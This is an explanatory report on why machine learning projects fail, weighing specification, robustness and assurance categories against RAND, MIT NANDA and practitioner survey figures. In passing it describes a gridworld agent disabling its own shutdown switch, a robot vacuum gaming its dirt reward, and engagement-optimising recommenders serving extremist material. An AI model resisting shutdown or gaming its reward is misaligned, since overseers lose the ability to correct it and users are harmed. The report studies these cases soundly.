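# Why machine learning projects fail to reach production, and whether the causes are specification, robustness and assurance failures

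## What counts as failure, and how the three classes are defined

Machine learning is a way of making software in which an algorithm derives rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them by hand. Banks use the resulting models to spot fraudulent payments, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and online shops to recommend goods. A model is in production when its intended users rely on it for real work, rather than trying it out in a pilot or test. Many projects end before production, and some models that reach it fail in use.

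Researchers in AI safety, which studies why AI systems behave in ways their makers did not intend, sort these failures into three classes. In a specification failure, the system does what its makers built or told it to do, but that is not what they wanted. In a robustness failure, it malfunctions because its inputs or surroundings differ from the ones its makers planned for. In an assurance failure, nobody can adequately monitor or control the system while it operates. These classes fit a self-driving car crash fairly well, but it is much less obvious that they explain why a company abandons a sales-forecasting model after eight months of work. Most figures on project failure concern abandoned projects like that one.

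### The life of a project

A hospital might want early warning of ward patients who are about to get worse. The team first has to turn that wish into a question a model can answer, such as which patients will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. It then collects past records, each of which needs a label, an entry that gives the right answer. The records have no entry for deterioration, so the team uses the closest available one, which is whether staff moved the patient to intensive care. That label is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. It is imperfect because a transfer also depends on whether a bed was free.

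The next step is training, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, explains. The designer chooses an objective function, a formula whose value is high when the model predicts badly and low when it predicts well. The algorithm then lowers that value by gradually adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The hospital's formula contains the proxy but not the original wish, so a patient who got worse but stayed on the ward while intensive care was full counts as having been fine.

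In evaluation, the team runs the model on records kept out of training and counts the errors. If those records come from the same hospital and years as the training data, the count says little about how the model would perform elsewhere. External validation partly addresses this by testing the model on data from a place or period that played no part in building it. During integration, engineers connect the model to the live record system, the alarm screens and the nurses' rounds. A model that works alone can fail at this stage if, for example, the laboratory results it needs arrive six hours late. After release, when the model is in production, staff monitor it by comparing its warnings with what happened to the patients. They also watch for drift, a growing difference between the data the model learned from and the data it now receives.

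Safety engineers divide the sequence in much the same places. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists five steps for developing a system: specify the desired properties, validate that they are desirable, design, implement, and verify. It puts monitoring and intervention during and after deployment under a separate heading, control. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) sorts methods for gaining confidence in a system by the stage at which engineers can apply them, and treats system integration as a separate stage.

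A fault can enter at one stage, and people may not discover it until several stages later. The hospital chose its label when it gathered the data, but the consequences of that choice may become visible only in monitoring. If the people who monitor also count transfers to intensive care, the consequences may never become visible.

### Four endings that people call failure

Some projects never reach release. In others, the owners release a model and later withdraw it. Some models do harm, and others stay in use but bring no benefit. For example, nurses may ignore a model's warnings or already know about the problem, so patients fare no better than before.

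Some of these endings are much better documented than others. Harm may be reported in newspapers or court records, as a withdrawal sometimes is. A cancelled project usually leaves a line in an internal budget, and a useless model that keeps running may leave no record, since nobody has a reason to report it. The endings also overlap, because a system can serve its owner's business and do harm at the same time. Rudner and Toner argue that the recommendation systems of Facebook and YouTube, which optimise for user engagement, appear to have learned to show some users disinformation and extremist material because it held their attention.

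Even a well-known case such as Amazon's résumé-screening tool can be hard to classify. According to Rudner and Toner, the company trained a model on the résumés of people it had hired, to rate applicants from one to five stars. After several months, the engineers found that the model gave lower ratings to résumés with words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much recruiters used the tool, so the project could count as stopped before release or as withdrawn, and also as harmful if recruiters acted on the ratings.

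Stopping a project before release can also be good engineering. A team that drops a project because evaluation showed its proxy was hopeless has used evaluation as intended. A count of unreleased projects mixes such decisions with lost budgets, missing data and changed priorities. The four endings describe what happened to a project, while the three classes describe why. A single cause, such as a bad proxy, can lead to any of the four endings, depending on who notices it and when.

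### The origin of the classes at DeepMind

The three-way scheme comes from a September 2018 blog post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. A forerunner with two classes appeared in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which built a set of small grid worlds for testing reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from a reward. Each world had a reward function, R, which the agent observed, and a performance function, R*, which was hidden from the agent and captured what the designers wanted it to do. Leike and colleagues called a task a robustness problem if R and R* were identical and a specification problem if they differed. They added that outside the laboratory R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wishes for, and that neither the agent nor the designer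 has access to it.

Ortega, Maini and colleagues kept both classes and divided specification into three levels. Rudner and Toner later explained the levels with a robot that has to move a mug:

- The ideal specification is what the designer wants: the mug in its new place, within a certain time, with neither the mug nor anything else broken.
- The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, for instance a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position.
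- The revealed specification is what the robot does when it runs.

If the designer's formula left out how hard the mug lands, it would score a cracked mug in the right place as a success. This is a gap between the ideal and the design. Amazon's tool has the same kind of gap, between "rate strong candidates highly" and "rate people like our past hires highly". A gap can also open between the design and the revealed behaviour, when the formula is sound but the system does something else because it learned badly or met a situation its training had not covered. The DeepMind post compares the ideal with the revealed behaviour, so it covers both gaps.

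The post added assurance, which has two parts, monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means that people can inspect the system and understand its activity. It includes interpretability research, which tries to work out why a model produces a given output. Enforcement means that people can restrain the system, in the simplest case by switching it off. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) illustrates the three classes with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot is rewarded for collecting dirt, it might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever, which is a specification problem. It might smash a vase because there were no vases in its training, which is a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether anyone can interpret the robot's control policy, or turn it off easily and safely.

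Some problems changed class once a third class was available. In one of Leike and colleagues' worlds, a warehouse, the agent's path to its goal crosses a tile that shuts it down half the time. A button off the direct route disables the shutdown. An agent that presses the button gets the highest reward, but the designers want the button left alone, so R and R* differ and the off-switch counts as a specification problem. Two years later, the 2019 ICLR workshop *Safe Machine Learning*, which was built on the DeepMind post, listed the same difficulty as an assurance problem called interruptibility. A problem's class seems to depend partly on the remedy one has in mind, which here could be a better reward (specification) or a more dependable off-switch (assurance).

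The overlap between classes hardly mattered for the scheme's original purpose. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced the post on the discussion forum LessWrong and quoted its aim, "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research". Two research programmes can share a problem without any loss. But an analyst who wants to count causes needs a rule for cases that fit two classes, and the scheme did not include one.

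### CSET's wordings

CSET brought the classes into policy writing in 2021. Rudner and Toner's overview, the first brief in CSET's *Key Concepts* series, defines each class as a property that a safe system should have. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) credits Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind team for the framework and defines the classes as kinds of failure. CSET staff later needed definitions precise enough to sort real cases, and the page for *CSETv0*, a coding scheme for the public AI Incident Database, gives another version.

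| | Specification | Robustness | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind post (2018) | Behaviour matches the operator's true intentions | The system stays within safe limits under disturbance | People can understand and control the system in operation |
| CSET overview (2021) | Behaviour matches the designer's intentions | The system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings | Human operators can easily analyse and understand the system |
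| Arnold and Toner (2021) | Fails when the system aims at something subtly different from what designer or operator intended | Fails when abnormal or unexpected inputs cause a malfunction | Fails when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system during operation |
| AI Incident Database | Fails when behaviour departs from the true intentions of designer, operator or others | Fails when features of the environment, or changes in it or in the inputs, make operation unsafe | Fails when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system during operation |

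These seemingly small differences in wording have large effects on any count of failures. Three of the four definitions of specification failure compare the system's behaviour with its designers' intentions. Taken literally, they cover nearly every accident, since designers hardly ever intend one. Arnold and Toner's definition is narrower because it requires the system to be pursuing the wrong objective. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 ICML tutorial, similarly describes specification problems as undesired behaviour that arises because the objective is only a surrogate for the desired one.

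Arnold and Toner invent a case in which a smartphone app detects skin cancer accurately in field tests but misses cancers on dark skin, because its developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. They classify this as a robustness failure. A coder who followed the incident database's wording literally could also classify it as a specification failure, because the app's behaviour departs from its designer's intentions. Arnold and Toner's definition of robustness also fits the case imperfectly, since a photograph of dark skin is unusual only relative to the training data and is neither abnormal nor unexpected to the person who takes it. The database's reference to features of the environment fits the case better.

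The overview keeps only half of DeepMind's idea of assurance. It requires that operators can analyse and understand the system, but not that they can stop it. *AI Accidents* includes control as well. It also covers human behaviour, as Arnold and Toner count operators who trust a system too much to intervene, and interfaces that make intervention awkward, as assurance problems. The overview explicitly leaves out how to integrate AI systems into existing networks and how to train operators. A reader who knows only the overview can end up with a much narrower notion of assurance. For example, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), which draws on CSET's definitions, treats assurance as analogous to interpretability. It judges the three classes important but insufficient for teams of people and machines in aerospace.

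Definitions of assurance also differ on timing. Arnold and Toner confine it to a system in operation, while the ICLR organisers wrote of monitoring, understanding and controlling a system both before and during its operation. More recent usage leans further towards the period before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the phrase "high-confidence assurances" under verification, to mean evidence that a system is what its developers claim and meets its specification. If a hospital abandons a model because nobody can show that it is safe, that is an assurance problem in this sense but not in Arnold and Toner's, since the model never ran. The choice of definition could therefore change whether many cancelled projects count as assurance failures.

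### OptiVolt: one system, two failures

Arnold and Toner describe two accidents in the same invented system. Enercorp, a large public utility, uses software called OptiVolt to control which of its power stations run. A machine learning model, trained on years of energy-market data, uses live information, from weather forecasts to economic trends, to predict prices and profits minute by minute. OptiVolt starts up power stations when the expected profit is high and shuts them down when it falls below zero, both without human approval.

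In Arnold and Toner's illustration of robustness, an engineer doing routine debugging at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed that OptiVolt reads. The data show a massive oversupply of power. The operator corrects the mistake within seconds, but by then OptiVolt has begun to shut down several major plants, and the region loses power. OptiVolt had the objective Enercorp wanted, but false input made it malfunction.

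A year later Enercorp runs a new version, OptiVolt2, which detects and discards obviously erroneous data. When an unprecedented heat wave sends electricity prices soaring, OptiVolt2 shifts production rapidly between plants to exploit local price differences and earns the company huge profits. But its algorithm ignores wear on the equipment. In the fifth week dozens of turbines fail, the grid becomes unstable and the blackouts return. This time every input is correct. The software maximizes profit, as designed, but Enercorp wanted profit without damage to its turbines. The data filter added after the first blackout could not have prevented this, because it did not change the software's objective.

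The brief's section on assurance uses three new cases instead of continuing the blackout story: a tanker captain who relies on a vision system that fails to sound the alarm, ambulance dispatchers who watch software send patients to a few overwhelmed hospitals and assume it is right, and an autopilot that dampens the pilots' attempts to correct it. But both blackouts also have features of an assurance failure. In the first, the software acts too fast for anyone to step in, a problem Arnold and Toner discuss under assurance. In the second, people at Enercorp either don't notice the strain on the turbines for five weeks or don't act on it. The second is also partly a robustness failure, because the designers had not foreseen the heat wave. If two accidents written to illustrate one class each fit more than one, accidents described in a short news story will do so more often.

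### Splitting an error into parts

Some of the overlap disappears when numbers are available. Suppose, in an invented example, that the hospital's warning model errs in 5% of cases when the team checks it against the proxy, transfer to intensive care. Doctors then reread the charts to establish which patients really deteriorated, and against that true outcome the model errs in 12% of cases at the same hospital. At a new hospital that adopts the model, it errs in 25% of cases, again against the true outcome.

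Write f(x) for the model's prediction about patient x, p for the proxy label and y for the true outcome. The three error rates are then probabilities:

a = P(f(x) ≠ p) at the home hospital = 5%

b = P(f(x) ≠ y) at the home hospital = 12%

c = P(f(x) ≠ y) at the new hospital = 25%

The error at the new hospital splits into

**c = a + (b − a) + (c − b)**

or 25 = 5 + 7 + 13. The 5 points are ordinary error, which any model has and which belongs to none of the three classes. The 7 points are the specification part: the place stays the same and only the yardstick changes, from the proxy to the thing that matters. The 13 points are the robustness part, where the yardstick stays the same and the place changes. Leike and colleagues' comparison of R with R* rests on the same idea, except that they assigned each task whole to one class, while the formula lets a single model have both faults in measurable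 amounts.

Assurance concerns who knows the figures and what they can do about them, so it adds no points of its own. If nobody at the new hospital measures the 25%, the hospital has an assurance failure on top of the other two, because its staff may go on trusting the 5% from the original evaluation. It also has an assurance failure if the staff know the true rate but cannot switch the warnings off.

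The formula is an identity, so its parts always add up to the total, but other splits are possible. Suppose the model errs against the proxy in 15% of cases at the new hospital. Changing the hospital first and then switching from the proxy to the true outcome divides the same 25% into 5 points of ordinary error, 10 of robustness and 10 of specification. The two splits differ because the proxy is worse at the new hospital, perhaps because intensive care there is more often full, and that effect belongs to the proxy and the move jointly. A part can also be negative, for example if the new hospital's patients are easier to assess. The 7 points are a net figure, so the proxy and the true outcome disagree for at least 7% of patients at the home hospital, but the disagreement may be much wider because some errors can cancel others.

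The proxy error costs almost nothing to measure, because the labels are already in the files. Measuring b requires paying doctors to reread charts, and measuring c requires paying them to do it again somewhere else. A project that measures only the proxy error ends with a single number, and nobody can recover the split from it.

### Two populations

Analysts have sorted incident records by class, but the figures on how often projects fail describe a different set of projects. An incident database covers systems that somebody released, or at least ran among people they could harm. The AI Incident Database scheme, for example, has fields for the sector of deployment, the party with operational control and whether anyone died, which assume a system in use. Company surveys measure how many projects reached production, and the failures they count are mostly projects that did not. Those include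 projects that ran out of money, never obtained their data or failed at integration, a subject that CSET's overview leaves out.

Even if the three classes covered every fault in both stopped projects and released models, their proportions could differ between the two groups, because testing catches some faults more easily than others. In another invented example, 40 of 100 hospital models have a bad proxy and a different 20 would break down at a new site. The hospitals reread charts before release, which stops 30 of the 40, but they test only on their own patients, which stops just 2 of the 20. Specification faults therefore outnumber robustness faults by 30 to 2 among the stopped projects. Among the released models, 10 have a specification fault and 18 have a robustness fault, so robustness would look like the main problem to anyone who studied incidents. Neither ratio matches the original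 one, in which bad proxies were twice as common.

Rudner and Toner write that the simplest specification problems usually become obvious well before anyone deploys the system, which is a reason to expect some filtering of this kind in practice. The problems that get through are subtle and may become apparent only over a long time or at large scale.

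## Surveys of how many projects reach production

Published figures for the share of projects that fail or never reach production range from about half to 95%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people counted. One survey asked engineers how many of their projects had gone live. Others asked companies whether AI had raised their profits, and the most quoted figure combines several questions.

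### A survey of 188 practitioners

For *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues surveyed people who build machine learning systems about their projects. They sent a questionnaire to partner companies and posted it on social media between January and April 2022. Of the 276 people who responded, 188 in 25 countries completed every part. Most were data scientists, and the largest group had only one or two years' experience with machine learning projects. The answers came mainly from the researchers' own countries, including Brazil, Turkey and Germany. The survey predates ChatGPT. About three-quarters of respondents worked on models that sort cases into categories, and a similar share worked on models that predict a number.

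A companion paper by Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, gives the wording of the questions. Respondents gave their best estimates of how many machine learning projects they had taken part in and how many of those had gone into a production environment, for example by release to the final customer. From 169 people's answers, Kalinowski and colleagues calculated that 45% of projects reach production.

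The other 55% did not necessarily fail, because the question covers every project a person has joined, including those still under way. A data scientist with four released projects and four unfinished ones would report 50%, even if all eight eventually succeed. Colleagues who worked on the same project would each count it, so large teams probably affect the result more than small ones.

The precision of the 45% is also misleading. Kalinowski and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 45.11% to 45.44%, which is far too narrow for the recollections of 169 people. They used bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result would vary if the survey were repeated. A computer draws 169 answers at random from the original 169, allowing repeats, and recalculates the percentage. It does this 1,000 times. The spread of those 1,000 percentages is normally the measure of uncertainty, but the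 published intervals seem to describe the uncertainty in their average, which varies less than a single percentage by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. An interval of that sort gets narrower as the computer draws more samples, even if no more people are surveyed.

A simpler question in the same survey supports this reading. About 54% of respondents used Scrum, a popular method for organising software work, and the published margin is 0.25 points either way. For a yes-or-no question put to at most 188 people, the ordinary 95% margin is at least

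1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 188) ≈ 7 points

Dividing 7 by 32 gives 0.22, close to the published margin. The same correction widens the margin on the production figure from 0.17 to about 5 percentage points. The true share could then be anywhere from about 40% to 50%, even assuming a random sample, which this was not. Kalinowski and colleagues describe their result as even worse than the 53% reported by Gartner, a research and consulting firm, but the top of the wider range is only about 3 points below Gartner's figure.

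Respondents also estimated that, on average, 39% of projects in production had someone monitoring their models. About a third of respondents put the share below 20%, while nearly a fifth put it at 80% or more. Multiplying the 39% by the average share of projects that reach production suggests that roughly 18 of every 100 projects end up as a monitored model in production. This figure is rough because both averages rest on personal estimates, but it bears directly on assurance. A team that could monitor its model but doesn't is no better informed than a team that can't. If an unmonitored model goes wrong, the failure won't appear in a survey or an incident database unless somebody outside the team notices it.

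In the survey's last question on problems, Kalinowski and colleagues asked what leads to project failure. They counted a project as failed if it produced no released product or was cancelled because it did not give the expected results. Respondents could name three problems, but the researchers analysed only the one each respondent considered most critical, which left 139 answers. One researcher grouped the answers by theme and three others reviewed the grouping. Difficulty in understanding the problem was by far the most common theme, followed by poor data quality and trouble managing expectations.

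The top answer only loosely matches specification failure. Some of these teams may have built a model that did what they asked but was useless to the customer. Others may never have worked out what the customer wanted and built nothing, in which case there is no system whose behaviour could depart from anyone's intentions. Poor data is an equally loose match for robustness, because bad records can ruin a model in training, before its surroundings change. Trouble with expectations fits none of the three classes, since a model can meet its specification and still disappoint someone who hoped for more. The 139 answers are also general opinions about why projects fail, not records of failed projects with known causes.

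### The claim that 80% of AI projects fail

The best-known figure for AI projects in general, that more than 80% fail, appears in *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND. RAND did not measure this figure. The blog post *More than 80% of AI Projects Fail, Rand Study Finds* (2024) quotes the report's sentence, which begins "By some estimates", but the post's title presents the estimate as RAND's finding.

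Other coverage altered it in different ways. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* correctly attributes the number to research that RAND cited, but changes RAND's "more than 80 percent" to "as many as 80%", which turns a minimum into a maximum. TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* presents the 80% as a claim of new research. The estimate may go back to Kahn's *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (2022), a Fortune newsletter about Arijit Sengupta, the chief executive of Aible, who wrote a book called *Why A.I. is A Waste of Money*. Even if it does, a reader would still need to know who counted the projects, when, and what they meant by failure.

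RAND's researchers interviewed 65 AI experts, ITPro reports. The table of contents of RAND's report lists methods and findings for interviewees from industry and from academia, but no survey of projects. Yet one of two further claims now attributed to RAND is that it studied 2,400 projects.

The other claim is that leadership caused 84% of failures. RAND's first set of findings does concern failures driven by leaders, and 84% might be the share of interviewees who mentioned them. Even then, the figure would describe people's opinions, because 65 interviews about experience in general cannot establish what share of failed projects leadership caused. Someone could also easily confuse it with the 84% in TechRadar's article, which is the share of business leaders who expect AI to have a significant effect on their organisation.

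### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Fortune (2025) reported in August that only about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots (projects using systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code) brought rapid revenue growth, while the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Fortune described a study with 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but the report lists interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

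Three days later, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) observed that the stock market had treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not exactly what the research had found. The 95% figure does come from the report, where Challapally and colleagues use it, or the matching 5%, in several places and with several meanings.

| Place in the report | The 5% or 95% is a share of | What counts as success |
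|---|---|---|
| Opening of the summary | Organisations | Any return at all |
| Next lines of the summary | Pilots | Millions in value |
| Section on moving from pilot to production | Custom AI tools | Reaching production |
| Note to the chart | Organisations, in Wiblin's reading | A marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, in the view of users or executives |

The methods appendix defines success differently again, as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. A tool could easily meet one of these standards and miss another. For example, a contract-checking tool that lawyers use every day has reached production but may not have earned anyone millions.

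#### Working through the funnel

The chart behind the headline shows how far organisations got with tools for a specific task, as opposed to general chatbots. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, took it apart in an episode that he recorded in February 2026. On Wiblin's (2026) reading, of every 100 organisations, 60 investigated such a tool, 20 ran a pilot and 5 put one into use successfully. The 95 that did not succeed therefore consist of

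- 40 that never looked into a custom tool,
- 40 that looked into one but ran no pilot,
- 15 that ran a pilot without reaching success.

Only those 15 had a pilot that could fail. The success rate is 5 in 100 among all organisations, but 5 in 20, or 25%, among those that tried a pilot. Written as a chain, the calculation is

60/100 × 20/60 × 5/20 = 5/100

and the last fraction before the equals sign is the one that "95% of pilots fail" ought to describe.

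For general chatbots, Challapally and colleagues did use pilots as the denominator. Their chart shows 50% of organisations piloting a chatbot and 40% implementing one, and they report a success rate of about 83% from pilot to implementation, although the rounded percentages give 80%. The same calculation for custom tools would have given a success rate of 25%, but the text beneath the chart reports a failure rate of 95%. The reported success rates are therefore about 83% for chatbots and 5% for custom tools, while the chart supports about 80% and 25%.

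Wiblin's correction counts organisations rather than pilots, so the claim about pilots could still be true. If the 20 organisations ran five pilots each and five organisations had one success each, 25% of the organisations would have succeeded, but only 5 of the 100 pilots. The interviewers asked each organisation how many pilots it had launched since January 2024 and how many it now used at scale, so the researchers should have at least some of the data needed to settle this. The report does not give those counts.

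Two other figures in the report are hard to reconcile with the chart. Tools that companies developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools they built themselves about 33%. Any mix of the two groups would succeed at least 33% of the time, which is above 25% and far above 5%. "Deployment" may be an easier standard here than "successful implementation". Projects that combined the two approaches, for which the researchers had insufficient data, may also have pulled the average down. Or the figures may not be success rates, because their table is headed "% of Deployments". In that case, about two-thirds of the deployed tools came from partnerships, and the table doesn't show how often either approach worked.

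#### What three successes in 52 can establish

Wiblin suspects that the 5% comes from the 52 interviews alone and represents two or three organisations. He is inferring this, since the report gives no count and notes that sample sizes vary. Neither two nor three out of 52 is exactly 5%, but three (5.8%) is close, and a sample of that size can establish little.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes among 52 randomly chosen organisations is

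C(52, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵²⁻ᵏ

where C(52, k) is the number of ways to pick k organisations out of 52. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which three or more successes would turn up only 2.5% of the time, which is 1.2%. The upper end is the value at which three or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time, which is 15.9%. So three successes in 52 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 80 and with one of nearly 1 in 6.

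The corrected figure, that a quarter of pilots succeed, is even less certain than the claim that 95% fail, because it is based on fewer cases. One-fifth of 52 is about ten organisations, and three successes in ten give an interval from 7% to 65%. Wiblin thinks that a quarter would be an impressive result, but concludes that the study is too weak to show anything new about how useful AI is to companies.

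These intervals are also valid only if the organisations were a random sample. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organisations willing to talk about AI may differ from those that declined, which could make their sample either more experimental or more cautious than companies in general. Correcting for that would require information about the companies that declined.

#### The critics' other points and the authors' side

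Wiblin also objects that the standard of success would count a project as a failure if it broke even or was on course to pay off a year later. The report gives this objection some support. According to its methods appendix, financial return was measured six months after the pilot, but large companies took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full implementation. A large company working at the usual pace could therefore have counted as unsuccessful only because it hadn't finished. However, Wiblin overstates his case when he writes that a quarter of custom tools rapidly turned a profit. According to the note to the chart, a lasting gain in productivity also counted as success, even without a profit.

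Wiblin's most serious charge is that all four authors develop or sell the kind of agent technology the report recommends, and that the report names NANDA itself as part of the solution without declaring a conflict of interest. That is a good reason to want the data behind the numbers, though it does not make them wrong. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes another critic, Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School, demanding that NANDA either release the full data or retract the report.

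The report is more careful in its notes than in its headlines. It is labelled "preliminary findings", and the note above the chart describes the percentages as only directionally accurate because they come from interviews, not company accounts. The appendix concedes that six months may be too short to judge complex systems, so the success rates may be too low. The report also found that people at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. It argues that this use helps individual employees without showing up in company profits, and that custom tools disappoint because they don't learn from feedback or fit into existing routines.

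When the researchers asked sponsors and users to rate the obstacles to wider use, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first and concern about the quality of the output came second. Unwillingness is not a specification, robustness or assurance failure. Poor output could be a specification failure, a robustness failure or ordinary error. One complaint about using the tools in core work was that they break in unusual cases and do not adapt, which resembles a robustness failure. The ratings reflect how often people said they met each obstacle, and the researchers warn that they do not measure how much each one mattered.

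### Company profits, and a forecast

A larger business survey supports part of the NANDA report's argument. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2025 global survey of 1,993 participants in 105 countries, 88% said their organisation used AI. But about two-thirds had not got beyond pilots, and 61% reported no effect on their organisation's overall earnings.

A model can be useful without visibly changing a whole company's profit. A bank's fraud model may save two million dollars a year, too little to notice in earnings of several billion. Savings may also take years to appear, and managers may be unable to separate them from the effects of other changes. A company that reports no effect on earnings may have ten models in production that all work as intended, or none. Survey answers about earnings therefore do not measure the share of projects that reach production, and they give no information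 about specification, robustness or assurance.

*Why AI Projects Fail*, a page from the Milwaukee School of Engineering, repeats Gartner's prediction that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept, an early trial of whether an idea works. The page sets this beside the 80% estimate in a passage on how many AI projects fail, but the prediction is evidence of what Gartner's analysts expected, not of what companies did. The prediction also starts from a later point than the NANDA chart, because it covers only abandonment after a proof of concept.

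### Ordinary software projects and cheap tests

RAND adds that AI projects fail at twice the rate of corporate IT projects without AI. If 80% of AI projects fail, that implies a rate of about 40% for the others. *More than 80% of AI Projects Fail, Rand Study Finds* instead cites a rule of thumb that up to 70% of IT projects fail in some way, which would make AI projects only slightly worse. The post also reports that just 6.4% of large US federal IT projects between 2003 and 2012 succeeded, which is well below the 20% success rate that an 80% failure rate would imply for AI projects.

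These baselines don't all measure the same thing. A project that fails "in some way" may have gone live late or over budget, while Kalinowski and colleagues count any released project as having reached production. To find out whether machine learning is unusually risky, someone would have to follow AI projects and other software projects of similar size in the same companies and judge both by the same standard. The claim that AI doubles the failure rate is presented without such a comparison.

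Even with a sound baseline, a high rate of stopped pilots could result from a sensible policy. Bonnie Titone, chief information officer of the power company Duke Energy, told Fortune (2021) that her company gave AI ideas eight weeks to show potential and shelved those that did not. She called this "safe-to-try" because staff could explore an idea without first making a full business case for millions of dollars. In Packt's *Why AI projects fail*, an interviewee who works for a drug company similarly argues that more than 80% of vaccines fail and nobody complains, because that is the nature of science.

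The comparison with vaccines holds only if the tests are cheap relative to the possible gain. Suppose that a pilot costs c, that a successful tool earns V after the costs of deploying it, and that a share s of pilots succeed. Running pilots pays on average if s × V is greater than c, or

s > c / V

If each pilot costs $100,000 and each success gains $4 million, a company breaks even when 2.5% of its pilots succeed. A company in which 95% of pilots failed would spend $10 million on 100 pilots and earn $20 million from the five that succeeded. If each pilot ran long enough to cost $500,000, the break-even rate would be 12.5%, and the company would lose $30 million on the same 100 pilots.

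The failure rate is 95% in both cases, but the cases differ in how early the company stops. Duke's eight-week limit keeps c small, whatever the reason a pilot fails. A survey that records only whether a project reached production counts a team that found that its proxy was useless in week six the same as one that found this out after two years.

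## Practitioners' accounts of why projects stop

Researchers studying why projects stop have mostly relied on the people who worked on them. They have interviewed engineers, analysed recorded talks, read published case studies and, at one company, watched developers at work for four years. The accounts often describe a misunderstood problem, data the team could not get, or a model that worked alone but failed once engineers connected it to other software. Only some of these causes are specification, robustness or assurance failures.

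### Who the practitioners were

The 65 people whom Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry interviewed for RAND's 2024 report were data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience of AI and machine learning models, according to Asia Financial's *Study suggests ways to overcome high failure rate in AI projects*. The researchers used one interview template for people in industry and another for academics. They set out the industry answers under five headings: failures driven by leaders, failures driven from the bottom up, poor data, too little investment in infrastructure, and immature technology. ITPro lists the five root causes that came out of this, in the following order:

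1. People misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem that the AI should solve.
2. The organisation lacks the data to train an adequate model.
3. The organisation cares more about using the latest technology than about solving the problem.
4. The organisation lacks the infrastructure to manage its data and deploy a finished model.
5. The problem is too hard for AI.

In universities, people did not see a project as a success unless it led to a publication, according to a passage of the report quoted in the blog post *AI Apocalypse*. A model that nobody uses can succeed by that standard, so the interviews with academics are little help in explaining why projects fail to reach production.

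Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check*, a commentary on the study, warns that the findings may overstate leaders' role in project failures, because most interviewees were engineers without management duties. An engineer may know that a manager dropped a project but not that a lost contract prompted the decision. People also tend to remember other people's mistakes better than their own.

*Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Mailach and Siegmund, 2023) analysed more than 66 hours of talks, in 73 videos, from an online community for people who put machine learning into production. The community recorded them between April 2020 and May 2022, before ChatGPT's release. About 59% of the speakers held management or other leading roles, and only 23% were data scientists or engineers. Mailach and Siegmund identified 17 anti-patterns, which are common ways of working that cause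 trouble, and traced them to 16 causes. They grouped the results under organisational silos, poor communication and a "leadership vacuum".

People in leading roles complain about leadership too, which partly answers Gradient Flow's objection, although a head of data science who blames the executives is still judging someone else's work. Some speakers also had a commercial interest in the problems they described, since about 15% of the companies sold machine learning platforms and another 15% were consultancies.

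Mailach and Siegmund conclude that the causes are mainly non-technical, but their method made that result very likely. They set out to study problems within and between teams, so they chose the first batch of videos by searching transcripts for the word "team" and keeping those in which a speaker discussed such problems. They chose the rest by looking for topics similar to those already found. The first search would probably have excluded a talk about a purely technical failure. The study is good evidence of organisational problems and how they arise, but it cannot show that they outnumber technical ones.

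### Misunderstood problems

RAND calls misunderstandings about a project's purpose the most common reason for failure, and respondents to Kalinowski and colleagues' survey also ranked difficulty in understanding the problem first. ITPro repeats an example from RAND's report in which business leaders ask for an algorithm to set the price of a product. The leaders need the price with the greatest profit margin, but the data scientists don't know this and may build a model that finds the price at which the company sells the most.

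As an invented example, suppose the product costs $8 to make. At a price of $10 the company sells 1,000 items and earns $2,000, while at $14 it sells 600 and earns $3,600. A model that maximises sales will choose $10 over $14, and it will pass every test of how well it predicts sales. Sales are a proxy for profit here, so this is a specification failure even on Arnold and Toner's narrow definition.

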